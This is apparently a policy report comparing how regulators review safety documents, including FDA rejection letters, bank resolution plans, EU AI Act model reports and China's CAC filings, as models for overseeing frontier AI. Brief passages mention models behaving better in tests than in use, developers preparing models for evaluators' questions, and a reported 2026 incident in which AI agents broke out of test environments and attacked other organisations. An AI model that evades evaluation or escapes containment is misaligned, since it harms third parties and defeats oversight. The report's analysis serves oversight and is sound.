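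In April 2026 the FDA stopped publishing new rejection letters after an unnamed drug company, through its lawyers, filed a petition against the practice, according to Fierce Biotech's *FDA releases 14 new drug rejection letters after 3-month pause* (2026). The company asked the FDA to give drug companies more say before publication and to remove all confidential information. The FDA released another 14 letters in July. In October the agency again committed to openness about its decisions in *Transparency Makes Modern Regulatory Science Stronger* (2026), but by November it appeared to have paused the releases again, according to *FDA appears to pause controversial speedy review program, complete response letter disclosures* (Liu, 2026).

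One obstacle to publishing the FDA's rejection letters is that the agency's own regulations treat the existence of an application as confidential. BioSpace's *FDA's radical transparency policy for rejections runs into legal uncertainty* (2026) quotes Elizabeth Jungman, a former chief of staff at the agency, as saying that publishing certain letters was "just not legal". The agency has since proposed to change the regulation and asked Congress for explicit authority.

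Publication may already have had some effect. According to BioSpace's *FDA’s CRL transparency policy is boosting biopharma accountability*, financial analysts said that companies had become more forthcoming about rejections, but one of them, Ritu Baral, had not yet seen a formal measurement. Repeating the 2015 study on the newer letters would settle the matter fairly cheaply. Meanwhile, the dispute is a good reason for lawmakers to decide on publication when they write an AI law, as the EPA did in its audit rule for chemical plants.

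### When would approval suit frontier AI?

In 2023 the psychologist Gary Marcus told Congress, as others have suggested, that AI needed a regulator like the FDA. Carpenter and Ezell, who examine what makes this kind of regulation work, define approval regulation as a system in which a company must test its product and the regulator uses the test data to decide whether the company may take a further step, such as selling the product.

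Companies follow the FDA's rules for trials because they need its approval, and the trial results allow the FDA to make an informed decision. Companies also expect the agency to be harder to satisfy than their own managers, so they test more than they otherwise would. A company with other drugs in development has a further reason to behave well, since it will deal with the same agency again.

Drugs are unusually well suited to this kind of review. A molecule is a clearly defined product, and the companies that develop new ones are well known. Large trials are hard to run in secret because hospitals and outside scientists take part, and unapproved medicines are hard to sell widely because insurers won't pay for them. Regulators also know most of the ways a drug can hurt people. For instance, they check for liver damage, and a trial with enough patients lets them estimate how often it occurs.

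Frontier AI has some of these features. Only a few companies can afford to train the most capable models, and the largest training runs use so much computing power that data centre owners or regulators may be able to detect them. But Carpenter and Ezell think the fit is poor in several other ways.

A developer or customer can give a model new abilities after release by training it further or connecting it to other software, and it is unclear when this creates a new product that needs its own approval. A failed drug usually does no harm in storage, but someone could steal or misuse an AI model before its developer releases it. An agency that controlled only release might therefore act too late, so it might also need to approve training.

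Above all, nobody has a good list of the catastrophic harms a model might cause or can estimate their probability. Tests mostly cover scenarios somebody has already imagined, and a model might behave better in a test than in use. Carpenter and Ezell think the greatest obstacles to approval are perhaps the lack of established indicators of catastrophic risk and the difficulty of enforcing rigorous tests and restrictions on development.

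Carpenter and Ezell say they are not claiming that approval regulation is impossible for AI. When American drug regulation began in 1906, regulators had no power to approve medicines before sale. Congress added that review in the 1930s and a requirement to prove effectiveness in 1962, as trial methods improved. AI regulators might similarly start with reporting duties and learn from them. Carpenter and Ezell also raise the objection that the worst harm might come before the regulators have learned enough. *Certified Safe* (2024), which favours approval regulation for frontier AI, also recommends several preparatory steps before regulators apply it.

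Most of these difficulties are much less serious for an agency that can only order corrections. It can see that a company has left out a failed test without knowing the probability of a catastrophe, but it needs to know which version of a model the document describes and which tests the company ran. Finding out which tests were run is hard because a developer can test a model on its own computers without any outsider noticing. Requiring developers to register important tests in advance, as drug companies register trials, would help a good deal and place little burden on them.

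### How banks plan for their own failure

Large financial institutions often can't close without disrupting the rest of the financial system, as the investment bank Lehman Brothers did worldwide when it went bankrupt in 2008. Congress responded in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 by requiring large banks to write resolution plans, also known as "living wills", that describe how they could go through bankruptcy fairly quickly without seriously harming US financial stability.

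Two agencies review the plans together. The Federal Reserve is the country's central bank and supervises the companies that own banks, while the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) insures deposits and deals with failed banks. In a letter to Citigroup, the Federal Reserve and the FDIC (2026) explained that the largest banks must submit a plan every two years, alternating between a full plan and a narrower one. The agencies' staff talk to the bank while it writes the plan, ask questions during the review and test some of what the bank claims it can do.

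The agencies can find two kinds of weakness in a bank's resolution plan. According to the Federal Reserve's *Agencies announce results of resolution plan review* (2024), a "shortcoming" raises questions about whether the plan is feasible, while a "deficiency" could undermine its feasibility. A bank can usually address a shortcoming in its next plan. If both agencies find a deficiency and conclude that the plan is "not credible" or would not lead to an orderly bankruptcy, they set a deadline for the bank to fix the deficiency.

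If a bank misses the deadline or sends back an inadequate answer, the agencies may impose tougher capital or cash requirements, or limit its growth and activities. If the bank still hasn't fixed the deficiency two years after these restrictions begin, the agencies can order it to sell parts of its business.

To satisfy the agencies, a bank often has to change its structure as well as its resolution plan. If its subsidiaries are too entangled to separate in a crisis, it has to simplify them. The agencies can demand this because the legal standard is whether the plan would work. An AI law could similarly require a safety framework to be workable as well as accurate, but reviewers would then have to judge the developer's actual safeguards.

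### The 2016 rejections

In April 2016 the Federal Reserve and the FDIC rejected the resolution plans of JPMorgan Chase, Wells Fargo, Bank of America, State Street and Bank of New York Mellon (Federal Reserve, *Agencies announce determinations and provide feedback on resolution plans*, 2016). It was the first time the two agencies had jointly found any plan "not credible" under their rule, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *Judgment on 2015 Domestic First Wave Resolution Plans* (2016). They gave the banks until 1 October to fix the deficiencies.

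The FDIC and the Federal Reserve did not jointly reject the plans of three other large banks. Only the FDIC found Goldman Sachs's plan not credible, and only the Federal Reserve found Morgan Stanley's not credible. Neither rejected Citigroup's plan, but the agencies told all three banks to address weaknesses.

The banks had filed these plans in July 2015, so the review took about nine months. At the time, banks had to file every year, which left them almost no time to use the agencies' comments before the next plan was due. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, recommended a longer interval, according to FindKnowDo's *Federal Reserve and FDIC Explain Recent Resolution Planning Determinations*. It also urged the agencies to publish the framework they used to judge the plans, which they did along with their decisions. The agencies took longer to review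 smaller banks' plans, finishing 16 of the 2015 plans only in March 2017, according to the FDIC's *Agencies Complete Resolution Plan Evaluation of 16 Domestic Firms* (2017).

All five banks resubmitted by October 2016. In December the agencies announced that four had fixed their deficiencies but Wells Fargo had not fixed two of its three. One concerned how the bank would simplify its legal structure, and the other concerned shared services that its subsidiaries would still need in a bankruptcy.

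The agencies barred Wells Fargo from establishing new international banking entities or acquiring non-bank subsidiaries. They gave it until the end of March 2017 to submit another revision and threatened to cap the size of its non-bank businesses if that failed too. The bank submitted a revised plan in time, and the agencies lifted the restrictions in April.

The agencies could therefore enforce their findings without closing a bank or fining it. The restrictions on Wells Fargo were fairly mild for a company that did most of its business in the United States, but the threat of stricter ones may have mattered more. The bank also had other reasons to cooperate with regulators, because it was in the middle of a scandal about accounts that its employees had opened without customers' permission. The case still took 21 months from the original plan to the end of the restrictions, and a frontier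 developer could release several models in that time.

### The disagreement over Citigroup

In June 2024 the FDIC and the Federal Reserve agreed that Citigroup's 2023 plan had a weakness but disagreed about how serious it was. The weakness was in the bank's ability to carry out its plan for derivatives, which are contracts whose value depends on something else, such as an interest rate. The FDIC called it a deficiency and found the 2023 plan not credible, while the Federal Reserve called it a shortcoming.

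When the agencies disagree over whether a weakness is a deficiency, their rule treats it as a shortcoming. Citigroup could so wait until its next plan in July 2025 to respond, and it avoided the tighter deadline and possible sanctions that follow a joint deficiency finding. The FDIC's board was also divided. In *Statement by Vice Chairman Travis Hill*, Hill (2024) argued against a deficiency finding because Citigroup was already working on longstanding data problems under several enforcement actions.

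Requiring two agencies to agree protects a company from one agency's mistake, but it also lets the more lenient agency decide, as happened with Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley in 2016. If a legislature splits the review of AI safety documents between two agencies, such as a technical body and a consumer protection agency, it should decide in advance what happens when they disagree.

In May 2026 the agencies told Citigroup that it had fixed the derivatives problem. They relied partly on reports from the bank's own risk managers and internal auditors, so the review wasn't entirely independent. They also said that a data problem in its 2021 plan was still open. They had identified it in November 2022 and asked for a plan to correct it by the following January (Federal Reserve, 2022). The bank was still working on it three and a half years later, which shows that a review can correctly identify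 a serious problem without getting it fixed for years.

### What did the bank failures of 2023 show?

Silicon Valley Bank, Signature Bank and First Republic Bank failed between March and May 2023. None of the three had a Dodd-Frank living will, so their failures do not show that such plans are useless. Congress had raised the main threshold for the requirement from $50 billion in assets to $250 billion in 2018, and Silicon Valley Bank's parent company was below the new threshold. The other two banks had no parent company for the requirement to cover.

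A separate FDIC rule required large insured banks to file their own resolution plans. Silicon Valley Bank filed its first in December 2022, about three months before it failed. Given how long the agencies had taken with earlier plans, it would have been almost impossible for them to review this one and have it corrected in that time. On 9 March customers withdrew $42 billion, and regulators closed the bank the next day. The government then guaranteed all deposits at Silicon Valley Bank and Signature Bank, including those above the normal insurance limit, because it feared the panic would spread.

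The Swiss bank Credit Suisse is a better test, since it had filed resolution plans for years, including one with the American agencies in 2015. When it ran into trouble in March 2023, the Swiss government used emergency legislation and public guarantees to arrange its sale to its rival UBS over a weekend. The authorities never tried the full resolution plan, so we can't tell whether it would have worked. But they evidently preferred an improvised sale, which is not very encouraging after years of preparation.

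These cases show that the review must cover the right companies and that a plan may be of limited use if nobody has practised it, not that reviewing plans is pointless. American regulators had already recognised the problem of unpractised plans. In 2022 the OCC, which supervises national banks, described the ability to fail in an orderly way as a matter of capabilities, "not just passing a paper test". In November that year, the Federal Reserve and the FDIC announced more testing of those capabilities.

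During their review of Citigroup's 2025 plan, the agencies tested the bank by describing a bankruptcy in which its subsidiaries needed more money than the company had available. They asked it to estimate the gap, find other funds and inform its senior managers and board, and it was able to do so. An AI regulator could set a similar test for a developer that has promised in its framework to shut down a dangerous model quickly. The regulator could ask the developer to withdraw a test model from every user, and could time how long that takes.

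## The European Union's review of model reports

Most frontier developers that sell models in the European Union give the AI Office a report on each model's risks around the time they release the model. Customers can start using the model before the AI Office accepts the report or even reads it. In this respect the European system is closer to the American rules for chemical plants than to the British rules for oil platforms. But the EPA can order a chemical company to revise its plan, and the AI Office has no equally clear power over a model report.

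### From Article 55 to the Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act covers "general-purpose" models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. Every company that provides one must keep technical documentation, set a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training content. Article 55 also requires companies whose models pose "systemic risk" to evaluate those models, assess and mitigate those risks, report serious incidents, and adequately protect the models and their physical infrastructure against attack, as Nemko's *EU AI Act enforcement starts with AI lab security requests* explains.

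A systemic risk is a risk specific to capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model poses such a risk if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (such as additions and multiplications).

The Code of Practice sets out what a company should write down and when officials should see it, which Article 55 leaves open. Independent experts drafted the Code for the Commission, and companies sign it voluntarily. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the part on systemic risk, along with a statement by the experts who chaired the drafting. The chairs had assumed that only 5 to 15 companies would have these duties. They cited estimates that hundreds of models could pass the threshold within a few years, and urged the Commission to raise it or find another way to limit the duties to the frontier. Otherwise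 the AI Office would have to divide its attention among many reports on fairly ordinary models.

*How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the companies that had signed by May 2026, and Meta as the most prominent one that had not. Companies that haven't signed must still comply with Article 55, but they have to show this another way. The Commission has said that it will trust signatories more and that other companies can expect more requests for information.

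### The safety framework

According to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, a company must notify the Commission when it knows it is developing one of the most advanced models. Under the Code, it must confirm its safety framework within four weeks of that notice and at least two weeks before it places the model on the market. It then has five business days to give the AI Office access to an unredacted copy. A company that used all the time allowed could therefore deliver the framework only a week before release. The Commission may receive the notice much earlier, as with an offshore operator's early notice in Britain, but the notice isn't an argument that the model is safe.

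In the framework, the company must define tiers of risk by what a model can do and describe the safeguards it would need at each tier. At least one tier must be above the model's current abilities, so that the company doesn't run out of thresholds. The company must also estimate when one of its models will exceed the highest tier any of them has reached. These forecasts may well be wrong, but they give officials some chance to prepare for a dangerous model before it exists.

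The company must reassess the framework every 12 months after it places the model on the market, or sooner if it has reason to think that the framework is no longer adequate or that the company isn't following it. The assessment must consider how the company expects to develop and use its models over the next 12 months. It must also list any times the company didn't follow the framework and give the reasons. The five-day rule covers only the framework and its updates, so the AI Office may have to ask for the assessment.

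### What goes into a model report

Commitment 7 of the Code requires a company to produce a model report before it places a model on the market. The company can cover several models in one report if it can't explain the assessment of one model without referring to the others.

The most important part of a model report is a detailed justification of why the model's systemic risks are acceptable. It must include the safety margin the company allowed for weak tests, later improvements to the model and safeguards that fail. The company must also state the foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold, and explain how it decided to proceed. These requirements make a model report closer to a safety case than an ordinary system card is. The safety case that Buhl and colleagues sketched similarly required the developer to set limits and write a new case once the model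 exceeded them.

The company must also describe how it trained the model and has used it, including for developing or testing other models. It has to set out all its safeguards and their limitations. It must include any available reports from outside evaluators, subject to confidentiality, or justify having used none. It must also outline how it intends to develop the model further over the following six months.

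The company must provide all test results relevant to understanding the systemic risks, and describe how it ran and scored each test and how it tried to bring out the model's full abilities. It must also attach at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test, and provide many more if the AI Office asks.

Under these rules, the hypothetical developer that stopped its tests after 20 of 200 attempts would find it harder to hide how few it ran. An honest description of the test would include the number. If the description were vague, an official could ask for 50 random samples, and the company would have only 20 to send. But the official would have to think to ask, and Commitment 7 doesn't specifically require a company to submit its original test plan.

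Other requirements are much harder to check. A safety margin must be "appropriate", and tests must be at least "state-of-the-art". An official can easily tell when a company has left out its samples, but the company can argue for months that its safety margin is appropriate.

### Delivery, delay and updates

The company must give the AI Office access to the model report by the time it places the model on the market. It may not redact anything unless a national security law requires it to. It may deliver the full report up to 15 business days late if the AI Office considers the company to be acting in good faith, but it must provide an interim report without delay.

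The interim report needs to contain only the company's reasons for proceeding and any information about material changes in the wider risk landscape, such as a new training method. The test results and samples can follow up to three weeks after release. In the invented case, the AI Office might have the company's conclusion for those three weeks but not the results an official would need to check it. The AI Office could refuse the delay to a company that had abused it before, which gives companies a small incentive to write good reports.

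A company must update the report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that the report's justification has been materially undermined. Examples include new tools or further training that change what the model can do, new uses, better testing methods, and evidence that the risk assessment was materially inaccurate. A serious incident or near miss can also be a reason, even if it involved only a similar model, which could be another developer's.

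If the company deliberately changes a model, it must finish the new assessment and the updated report before making the changed version available. It must complete other updates within a "reasonable amount of time". The company must give each update to the AI Office within five business days of confirming it, though the 15-day delay is also available.

The company must also update the reports on its most capable models at least every six months. It can skip an update if the model hasn't changed, if a more capable model will replace it within a month, or if the model counts as no riskier than one the company has already shown to be safe. This rule probably explains the six-month interval in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*.

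A model that a company uses only internally may never need a model report, because the duty to submit one depends on placing the model on the market. Signatories promise to assess risks throughout development, and their frameworks must take account of the models they are developing and using. But the Code doesn't require them to send the AI Office a report on each of these models.

The company itself decides whether the risks are acceptable, and the Code forbids it to proceed if they aren't. The Code sets no deadline for the AI Office to read the report or respond. The company can't take silence as agreement, because officials may not have read the report yet.

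### Requests, evaluations, measures and fines

The duties for providers began to apply on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could enforce them only from 2 August 2026. In between, the AI Office talked with the companies about their practices in what it calls technical compliance dialogues. The Commission still describes these dialogues as "a first tool of choice" and may use its formal powers where the dialogues are not sufficient.

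Under Article 91, the Commission can request the documents a company has drawn up under Articles 53 and 55, which Christoph takes to include model reports. It can also request any other information it needs to assess whether the company complies with the Act, as Mishcon de Reya's *Article 91 Power to Request Documentation and Information* sets out.

Article 92 of the AI Act lets the AI Office evaluate a model itself, but it must first consult the AI Board, on which the member states sit. It may check the company's compliance if the information from an Article 91 request was insufficient. It may also investigate a systemic risk, particularly after an alert from the Act's scientific panel, without having to show that the company's documents were inadequate. The Commission can appoint independent experts and request access to the model, including its source code.

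Article 93 allows the Commission to ask the company for mitigation measures if an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern" of a systemic risk. The Commission can also ask the company to restrict sales of the model, withdraw it or recall it. Before the Commission makes a request, the AI Office may hold a structured dialogue with the company. If the company offers to mitigate the risk, the Commission can make the company's commitments legally binding and close the matter. Christoph compares this to EU competition law, where companies often settle an investigation by promising to change their behaviour.

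The Act uses the word "request" throughout, but refusing can be expensive. The maximum fine in the European Commission's *Article 101* is 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 101 AI Act Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models* gives four grounds for a fine:

- infringing the Act
- ignoring a request for information, or supplying incorrect, incomplete or misleading information
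- failing to comply with a measure requested under Article 93
- refusing access for an evaluation

A company can be fined on any of the four grounds only if it acted intentionally or negligently. Christoph puts the maximum fine for Alphabet, Google's parent company, at more than €9 billion. He also mentions a lower maximum of 1% for withholding information or access, but Article 101 sets the same maximum for all four grounds.

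### Access to the model and the right to reply

The Act left the details of evaluations and fines to a later regulation. That regulation, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755*, came into force on 10 August 2026, eight days after the enforcement powers began to apply.

The Commission can request every level of access that the company gives its own employees. This may include the model's weights, which are the numbers that determine its behaviour, and the computers that host it. Evaluators may also inspect and modify the system while they interact with it. The company must ensure that technical limits don't materially hinder the evaluation. The Commission can also set minimum speeds, because slow answers limit how many tests evaluators can run.

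The Commission can also require the company to disable any logging that could record what the evaluators do. Otherwise the company could learn which questions they ask and prepare the next model for them. Staff-level access also lets evaluators test for abilities that safeguards may hide in the public interface.

A developer could object that this access exposes its most valuable secrets to people who might work for a competitor. The regulation requires the Commission to consider an expert's ownership, staff and contracts, including any contract with a developer over at least the previous 12 months. Experts must protect confidential information, and the company can object to an expert. But an expert can be removed on the company's evidence only if that evidence "manifestly and unequivocally" proves that the expert doesn't meet the criteria.

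Companies could also object to being fined on evidence they haven't seen. Before fining a company, the Commission must send it preliminary findings and give it at least 21 days to reply in writing, and the company can ask for more time. The reply may be up to 50 pages, not counting annexes. The company receives every document the findings mention, with redactions to protect other people's secrets. In principle, only named outside lawyers, economists and technical experts may see the whole file without redactions, and they may not show it to the company's own staff. This seems a reasonable compromise, though an outside expert may not understand a developer's systems as well as the engineers who built them.

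The 21 days don't apply to urgent interim measures. The Commission can order them before it opens proceedings if there is a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects. It needs only a prima facie finding of infringement, one that looks justified on the initial evidence. The measures can include preventing a company from making a model available.

An interim ban is the closest the EU comes to a power to stop a release in advance, but officials would have to learn of the danger in time. The model report may arrive only on the day of release, so they would have to rely on the framework, earlier dialogues or a whistleblower. The regulation is supposed to set out arrangements for evaluations and fines, and a company might argue in court that an interim ban on release goes further. The Commission could reply that Article 93 already provides for restricting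 models.

The AI Office also needs enough people to use these powers. The chairs of the Code's safety chapter wanted the office's safety unit to grow to 100 staff. In May 2026, Christoph still described the unit that oversees models with systemic risk as small, and cited a recommendation by the organisation Pour Demain for at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. The AI Office can also draw on a scientific panel of 60 independent experts and has appointed the Oxford computer scientist Alessandro Abate as its lead scientific adviser, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*.

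### Can the AI Office order a company to rewrite its report?

The Commission probably cannot directly require a developer to correct its model report. The closest power is in Article 93 of the AI Act, which allows the Commission to request "appropriate measures to comply" with certain obligations. Correcting a document could surely be such a measure. But in the original text of the Act, which Mishcon de Reya's *Article 93 Power to Request Measures* reproduces, those obligations are in Articles 53 and 54, not in Article 55, which contains the duty to assess and mitigate systemic risk.

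Article 53 covers technical documentation, and Article 54 covers the representatives that foreign companies must appoint in the EU. The Commission could therefore request corrections to a company's technical documentation, which may contain some of the same test results as the model report. On this wording, it couldn't use that power to demand a better argument that the model's systemic risks are acceptable.

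One of the Act's recitals, the explanatory paragraphs at the start of the law, supports a broader reading. In the text that Springlex reproduces, it treats requests for appropriate measures as a way to enforce providers' obligations in general. Courts use recitals to interpret unclear provisions, but a list of two article numbers is fairly clear. The EU amended parts of the Act in July 2026, and a change to this list would settle the question.

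There are still several indirect ways to get a report corrected. The simplest is for officials to raise the problem in a compliance dialogue. A company that will deal with the AI Office for years has good reason to fix an obvious mistake, and the correction may never become public.

The Commission can also send a formal request for information. If it asked the invented developer about its unfinished test, the developer would have to answer truthfully or risk a fine. After admitting that it stopped early, the developer could hardly keep claiming that its assessment was adequate, and the Code requires an update if the assessment was materially inaccurate. The Commission could also formally request the model report itself. The developer would then have to correct the report before handing it over, or risk a fine for supplying misleading information.

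If the developer still refused, the Commission could open proceedings for an infringement of Article 55. It would have to argue that the developer had failed to assess the risk properly, because breaking a promise in a voluntary code isn't automatically a breach of the Act. A fine would penalize past conduct, though most companies would presumably correct the report to avoid another fine.

The Commission could also evaluate the model and, if it found a serious risk, request mitigation measures. The developer might then offer to correct its report as part of a binding commitment. However, if the evaluation showed that the model was harmless to the public, the Commission would have no grounds for requesting mitigation, and the unsupported sentence could stay in the report.

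The Commission therefore has clearer power to take a model off the market than to correct its model report. The FDA was in a similar position with drug labels before 2007. The AI Office is somewhat better placed, because it can combine negotiation with questions that the company must answer truthfully. But it has no procedure like the FDA's current one for ordering label changes.

### The first requests for information

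The Commission used its new powers within a month, sending its first requests for information in August 2026. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, whereas a law firm's note on Mondaq gives 29 August. The earlier date is almost certainly right, because Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported on 26 August that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, had confirmed that the requests went out that week.

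One set of requests concerned safety and the other copyright and training data. According to Euractiv and Mondaq, more than 30 companies received the copyright questions. Virkkunen later said that about ten companies received the safety questions and about 20 the copyright questions, according to TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*. Euractiv and Mondaq may have mistaken the combined total for the number of copyright requests.

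The Commission didn't name the recipients at first. Virkkunen confirmed in October that they included OpenAI, Anthropic and some Chinese companies. Some providers of advanced models received no questions because the AI Office had already been in close contact with them.

In the safety requests, the Commission asked how companies protect their models from theft, whether by people or by AI. It also asked how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with recommendations from outsiders, and how they monitor models after release. It sent guidance on outside evaluation with the requests. These subjects all belong in a model report or framework, so the AI Office presumably either lacked this information or was unsatisfied with what it had.

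The document was titled "Simple request for information", which Mätzler thinks understated its importance. Euractiv explained that if a company doesn't answer, the Commission can send a second request and fine the company if it ignores that one too. Article 101 doesn't require a second request before a fine, so the Commission may be choosing to start gently.

The requests followed the summer's incidents, in which agents built on OpenAI and Anthropic models broke out of test environments and attacked other organisations. In September, a Commission spokesperson said it was high time for providers to get their most advanced models under control, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). The Commission was also building its own secure environments to test such models and was in close contact with OpenAI and Anthropic about this.

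By November all the companies had replied, and the AI Office was analysing their answers. On 6 November it sent further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic. According to DN's *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic sobre ataques*, the office asked how many incidents there had been, what had happened in Europe, which models were responsible and how the companies had changed their practices.

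Signatories of the Code must report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days of learning that their model was involved. Virkkunen said OpenAI and Anthropic had reported incidents, but the Commission still had no overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). She added that companies themselves sometimes don't know what their agents are doing. If so, ordering a company to correct its report would achieve little until it had found out what happened.

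Virkkunen also said in October that warnings about AI wiping out humanity might be partly marketing, but that a company shouldn't put a system on the market if it calls that system very dangerous, according to cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*. If companies expect officials to treat an alarming sentence as a reason to block a model, they may write fewer such sentences. The Code tries to avoid this problem for incidents by stating that an incident report is not an admission of wrongdoing.

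Some news outlets reported that the AI Office was already investigating the two companies. Constantin (2026), in *'AI must remain under human direction'*, relayed such a report from Euronews in October and noted that lawyers dispute how far the Act reaches. In November, however, Virkkunen said the Commission could open investigations later. As of early December, the Commission does not appear to have announced any formal proceedings, fines or requests for measures against a developer over its safety documents.

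It is too early to conclude that the Commission won't use its stronger powers. Christoph points to the Commission's enforcement of the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. The Commission opened proceedings against X within months of the main duties taking effect in August 2023, but none of its early cases led to a fine in the first year.

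## China's security assessment before public release

In China, a company generally must pass a government review before offering a chatbot to the public. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which regulates the internet, examines the company's own security assessment and gives the service a filing number if it passes. The European AI Office, by contrast, might not receive a model report until the day of release. But the Chinese review mainly concerns prohibited content, and its tests don't measure whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer network.

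### Which services need to file?

The CAC and six other government bodies issued the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services in July 2023. Under Article 17, a provider must carry out a security assessment and file its algorithm if its service can influence public opinion or mobilise the public. The rules don't define these terms, but in practice the requirements apply to every AI service open to the public, as Pi, Li and Singh explain in *Understanding the Role of Algorithm Registers in AI Governance* (2026).

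According to Sabio's (2026) guide for foreign companies, *What is China's AIGC Filing?*, the requirement generally doesn't cover internal research or systems used only by a company's own staff. A frontier developer could therefore use a powerful model internally for months without filing anything.

A company that trains, fine-tunes or hosts its own model needs a full filing. A company that only connects an app to a model that has already completed a filing can instead register the app with the local CAC office. Registration is simpler and involves no substantive approval, so officials don't have to assess the same model again for every app.

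The legal basis for delaying a launch is somewhat unclear. Article 17 sets no filing deadline and refers to the 2022 rules on recommendation algorithms. Those rules give a company ten working days after launch to file, according to *广州市算法备案、大模型备案及登记指引*, a guide from the Guangzhou city government. In practice, officials expect providers of large models to complete the filing before launch. Pi and colleagues found no explicit legal basis for the face-to-face consultations and tests that form part of the review. Companies still have good reason to cooperate, because one that doesn't file may have to withdraw its service or pay a fine, and some app stores won't list an app without a registration number.

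### From self-assessment to filing number

The company first assesses its own service or hires an outside firm to do it. *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), a technical document from TC260, the national standards committee for cybersecurity, describes the assessment report. The company marks each requirement as "conforms", "does not conform" or "not applicable", and must provide evidence for every "conforms". If it doesn't meet a requirement, it can try to prove that another measure works equally well, or explain how it plans to comply later.

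If the company did the assessment itself, its legal representative, the person responsible for the safety assessment and the person responsible for the legal part must all sign the report. The national standard that followed in 2025 doesn't repeat these instructions, so the CAC may now expect a different form.

The report is closer to a checklist than to a safety case, because the company doesn't have to argue that a service that meets every requirement is safe.

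The company submits the report with its business licence, technical information about the algorithm and a description of the product, including the number of monthly users and the protections for minors. For a large model, it also submits its user agreement, data-labelling rules, list of blocked keywords and test questions. A European model report needs only a few samples from each test, so the Chinese file is more complete on this point.

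The provincial CAC office receives the file and passes it to the national CAC. Pi and colleagues describe repeated rounds of consultation and testing with the local office. Officials presumably ask for corrections during these rounds, much as HSE's specialists do when they assess an oil platform. But the CAC doesn't publish the file, so outsiders can't compare the first version with the last or see what officials objected to.

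If the service passes, the CAC gives it a number and adds it to a public list. Each entry contains little more than the company's name, the product's name and purpose, and the number. The CAC publishes registrations in batches as Word documents, with no searchable database. Once an app is running, its provider must display the name and number of the model it uses.

Companies must report changes to the filed information within ten working days. The requirements are less clear when a company replaces the model behind a service. Under the 2025 standard, companies are to repeat their own safety assessment after an important update, but the standard doesn't mention a new review by the CAC. In November 2025, DeepSeek had only two entries in the CAC's broader register of algorithms. The first dated from June 2024, seven months before the company launched the model that made it famous.

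### How many services have completed a filing?

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) reported in *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026) that 1,245 generative AI services had completed a filing and 955 apps or functions had registered by 31 October 2026. In September and October, the CAC added 133 filings and local offices added 224 registrations.

MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) reports 748 filings by the end of 2025, 446 of them from that year. That is an average of about 37 a month in 2025, which rose to about 50 a month in the first ten months of 2026. The totals count services, not models or companies, as ABC Color's *China eleva a 1.245 los servicios de IA generativa registrados en el país* (2026) points out.

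In the same two months, the CAC recorded a change to one existing filing. More than 1,100 services were already on the list, so very likely more than one of them got a significantly different model. Officials may have reviewed other updates without changing the public entries, or companies may have made them without a new review.

The CAC's announcement does not include waiting times, the number of pending applications, or the number the CAC refused. Nobody can work out the waiting times from the number of completed filings alone. If applications arrive and leave at a steady rate, the average wait equals the number pending divided by the number completed per month. The CAC completed about 66 a month in September and October, so the average wait would be about two months if 130 companies were waiting and about ten months if 650 were.

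The figures show that a state can require approval for more than a thousand AI services without bringing its industry to a halt, which counts against the claim that review before release is unworkable in principle. But they don't show how carefully officials read the files. Pi and colleagues doubt that the authorities can fully verify such detailed submissions, and they didn't set out to measure whether the system works. Some local governments also have an interest in successful filings, which they use to attract AI companies. Shenzhen, for instance, offers up to 1 million yuan for each registered algorithm.

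The number of filings may also matter less for frontier AI than it seems. An agency that supervised only the few frontier developers would need fewer reviewers than the CAC, but those reviewers would have to know much more about dangerous capabilities.

The CAC and its local offices also look for services that break the rules after release. According to *人工智能月刊* (2026), the monthly bulletin of the law firm Merits & Tree, the CAC reported in July 2026 that the first phase of a campaign had dealt with more than 14,000 non-compliant AI products. Some of these products may have had a filing but broken other rules, so the figure doesn't measure how many companies avoid the review altogether.

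### What the national standard tests

The current standard, the State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), took effect on 1 November 2025. It lists 31 risks in five groups:

- eight kinds of content that violate "socialist core values", such as inciting people to overthrow the socialist system, promoting terrorism or spreading false information
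- nine kinds of discrimination
- five commercial violations, such as infringing intellectual property
- seven violations of other people's rights, such as defamation or endangering someone's health
- inaccurate or unreliable answers in services with higher safety requirements, such as medical information

The company needs a bank of at least 2,000 test questions that covers all 31 risks, with at least 50 questions for each risk in the first two groups and 20 for each of the others. It also needs at least 500 questions that the model should refuse and 500 that it should answer. The questions it should answer must cover subjects such as China's political system, history and "heroic martyrs", so a company can't pass by making its model refuse to discuss China at all. The company should update the questions at least once a month.

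The assessment then uses random samples:

| What the assessor checks | Minimum sample | Required result |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, by hand | 4,000 items | 96% acceptable |
| Training data, with software | 10% of the data | 98% acceptable |
| The model's answers, by hand | 1,000 questions | 90% acceptable |
| The model's answers, with software | 1,000 questions | 90% acceptable |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300 questions | refuses at least 95% |
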